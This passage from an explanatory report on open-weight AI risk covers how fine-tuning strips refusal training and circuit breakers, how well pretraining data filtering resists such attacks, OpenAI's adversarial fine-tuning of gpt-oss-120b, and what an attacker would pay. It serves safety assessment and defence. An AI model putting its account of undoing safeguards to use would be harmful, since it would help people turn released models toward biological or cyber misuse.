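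The training problems also have to require the model to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that alter strings of text. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to apply new pairs and longer chains, while next-token training on the same data did not. But when the reinforcement learning covered only single functions, the model failed to combine them. This may explain a result in *OMEGA* (2025), where models trained on two mathematical skills separately rarely solved problems that needed both.

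Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, are more sceptical. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 to 60 percent, while those that knew both passed 95 percent by learning when to use each. No model invented the method it lacked. The disagreement with Yuan and colleagues is partly about definitions, because they count longer chains of known steps as a new skill, while Krishnamurthy and colleagues count them as an improvement to an old strategy.

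Forgetting can hide what a model learns. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on hard problems did the most to expand the range of problems a model could solve, but that long training on them made it forget easier ones. In mathematics and programming, where base models are already strong, the losses can outweigh the gains. Models have less to forget on unfamiliar tasks, which fits the results of ProRL. However, the problems that models could no longer solve after training in Yang's study were mostly hard, so forgetting easy problems can't be the whole explanation.

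A few worked solutions can help when a model never finds the answer by itself. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave a model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its current limit, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The gain can't be credited entirely to reinforcement learning, because the teacher supplied outside information. The method needs very few examples but a lot of computing, since finding the problems took up to 256 attempts at every candidate in each round.

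## What does the difference mean for the risks of a released model?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, fine-tune them and share the result, and nobody can recall the copies. A safety assessor therefore has to consider what other people could turn the model into, as well as how it behaves at release. If a model fails a test of a dangerous ability but has the ability in hidden form, a hobbyist may be able to bring it out with a few examples. If the ability is missing, someone has to find suitable training text, pay for the computing and know how to use both. Donoway and colleagues point out that the barrier to adding a missing ability is higher and more predictable, but that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can behave identically before fine-tuning.

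On the wrapper account, refusal training hides an ability without removing it, so the ability can easily return. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent testers have undone, within several hundred fine-tuning steps, even the best safeguards added after pretraining. A refusal rate therefore describes only the model as released. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open model with 501 billion parameters, refuses 88.9 percent of harmful requests, but a fine-tuned copy could have a very different rate.

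### Models that never read the text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can make a dangerous ability truly absent from a model. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some, they first removed biology documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

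The filtered models were tested on questions about related but fairly harmless biology. When they had to judge each answer without seeing the other choices, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge.

The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Three hundred million tokens is 3,000 times the upper end of the most common small runs, but well short of a domain run on billions of tokens.

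The later safeguards used circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal states when it processes harmful text. A second test shows why they failed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. General articles could hardly have taught the models specialist biology, so the models with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge.

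Filtering did not stop models from using information in their prompts. When the researchers supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can find the text can also read it without a model, which limits how much the model adds. Casper and colleagues caution that nobody seems to have tested how well a large model without the background knowledge would do on complex tasks with a search tool.

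Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, while a tendency such as writing abusive text needs no precise knowledge and is much harder to filter out. Their models were also weak for their size and had no chat training, so the 300 million figure may not apply to a leading model.

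### How durable is filtering?

Later studies disagree about how much fine-tuning it takes to undo filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They also trained some of the models at regular intervals to predict some of the removed text worse. They then measured how many tokens of fine-tuning on medical papers it took for each model to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about one billion parameters, it took 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million with the added suppression.

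Both numbers are much smaller than 300 million, but they measure something different. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether models could answer questions. The safer conclusion from *DETER* is that, by its own measure, suppression during pretraining made filtering about 20 times harder to undo.

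It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to protect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that removing individual medical tokens from the training data worked better as models grew. In their largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that recovering a filtered ability costs more in larger models, though it puts the cost of one full fine-tuning attack at only about $50. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, however, removing whole documents became no harder to undo as models grew from 113 million to about one billion parameters.

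A filter can also miss text that teaches the same ability indirectly. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a biological model whose developers had left out hazardous data. On some of the relevant predictions, a simple readout of its internal states performed about as well as a model trained without filtering. The ability could apparently still be recovered without any fine-tuning.

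### OpenAI attacks its own model

When OpenAI finished gpt-oss-120b, nobody could list the model's hidden abilities. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. This attacker could do a great deal of further training but not build a comparable model from scratch.

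The researchers used reinforcement learning, first to stop the model refusing and then to improve its performance in each field. They compared the results with three kinds of baseline:

- OpenAI's own closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk.
- Open models that attackers could already download, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.
- Human experts, on the biology tests where OpenAI had their scores.

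Fine-tuning substantially improved the model's performance in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it declined them all, while the fine-tuned model beat the approximate expert score. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main biology tests and lower than o3 on the other three. In cybersecurity, where the released model never refused the test tasks, fine-tuning made little difference.

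Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability beyond what open models already offered, without advancing the frontier much. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI decided to publish the weights partly because of this finding.

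OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. If anything, this made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. The training method is a more serious limitation. Reinforcement learning is poor at teaching facts, so the study tested elicitation thoroughly but the teaching of new knowledge much less. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out, might have produced larger gains.

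They found one sign that putting removed text back may bring no quick gain. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology collections in gpt-oss's pretraining data, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that cut. But halving a collection is much weaker than removing a subject, because the remaining half may repeat many of the same facts.

### What outside reviewers thought

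OpenAI asked outside groups to review the method but not to repeat the experiments, explaining that few organizations outside the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure. One reviewer, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including training on data closer to one of the main biology tests. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed.

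The remaining disagreement was about how much capability is dangerous. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not share the thresholds or its reasons for them. Outsiders could therefore check whether OpenAI had tried hard to raise the scores, but not whether a given score should have stopped the release. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review.

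Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks before release. Their survey mostly covers models up to 2025, so newer examples may exist.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack proves that someone can reach the ability with that much training. As the chess experiments showed, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker used the wrong examples or method. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this limit applies to their own attacks.

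Failed attacks are stronger evidence of a model's resistance when they are more varied and better funded, and when assessors know what was in the model's training data. A failure after a few hundred examples is weak evidence if the training data is unknown. *Deep Ignorance* provides much stronger evidence because its models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, and the researchers had filtered the pretraining text themselves. It also included unfiltered models of the same design, which helps show that the missing text made the difference. OpenAI had no such comparison model for gpt-oss, although it tried several methods in cybersecurity, and none raised scores by more than four percentage points.

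An assessor can also look at how a model improves during an attack. *Bits That Count* proposes that its measure of the information a model learns could help identify which abilities would be easy to unlock in a released model. If the model improves after learning very little information, small changes to the method may bring out much more of the ability.

### What an attacker would have to pay

The table compares computing costs, using the H100 price and speed from earlier except where noted. The Beam figure counts only the 23.4 billion parameters active for each token. Its upper end assumes the slower speed that Ganesan achieved with a small model of the same general type.

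| Training | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, 100,000 tokens, 40 passes | $0.35 |
| Attack in *Deep Ignorance*, about 300 million tokens | $170 |
| 7-billion-parameter model, 20 billion tokens | $1,700 |
| Beam, 20 billion tokens | $6,000–21,000 |
| Budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker | $1 million or more |

The second figure comes from the 17 hours that O'Brien and colleagues used on two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, at $5 per GPU-hour. An individual could easily afford that. Data may be the greater obstacle. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the collection that supplied their biology text and test questions, though that sum also covered other fields. They expect good training data for an attack to cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether data is a real barrier.

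Size is another obstacle. Full fine-tuning of Beam would need about a hundred H100s for memory alone, and people who can run them. So cheaper computing lets amateurs do some of the fine-tuning that only companies could do before, but mostly on small models.

Better base models may further expand what small-budget fine-tuning can add, even if computing prices stay the same. As open models improve, an ability that once needed a costly run may need only a few examples, as reasoning did in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. OpenAI's comparison soon became outdated for a similar reason. OpenAI reports that after outside biosecurity experts had tested gpt-oss against a DeepSeek model, two newly released open models performed at a similar level to the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

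### The attackers in safety frameworks

Most safety frameworks describe potential attackers only vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in 12 developers' published policies as of April 2026. Magic, which develops coding models, was unusually specific and described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others used terms such as "low to medium resourced actors" without figures, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no particular attacker for weapons or cyberattacks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had largely published no such descriptions.

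These descriptions mostly concern the person who would use the model to do harm, who need not be the person who fine-tunes it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, deal with this directly. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. It divides outsiders into four groups:

- Ordinary users, who do not change the weights.
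- Skilled developers, who use adapters and similar tools on a single machine.
- Professional teams, who can carry out full fine-tuning.
- Well-resourced groups, with skills, data and computing comparable to a developer's own.

A professional team can remove a released model's safeguards and publish the result, and an ordinary user then only has to download it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it, and they consider it necessary to try fine-tuning attacks on the model before release. They don't give a dollar figure for that group's budget.

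The same reasoning applies to abilities that someone has to teach the model. The cost of teaching them protects the public only until one group pays it and shares the weights, and that group may mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then publishes the new model. OpenAI's study did not cover that case.

Because a developer can't withdraw published weights, Tse and colleagues suggest releasing riskier models in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own service, and released the weights last, after the safety evaluations.
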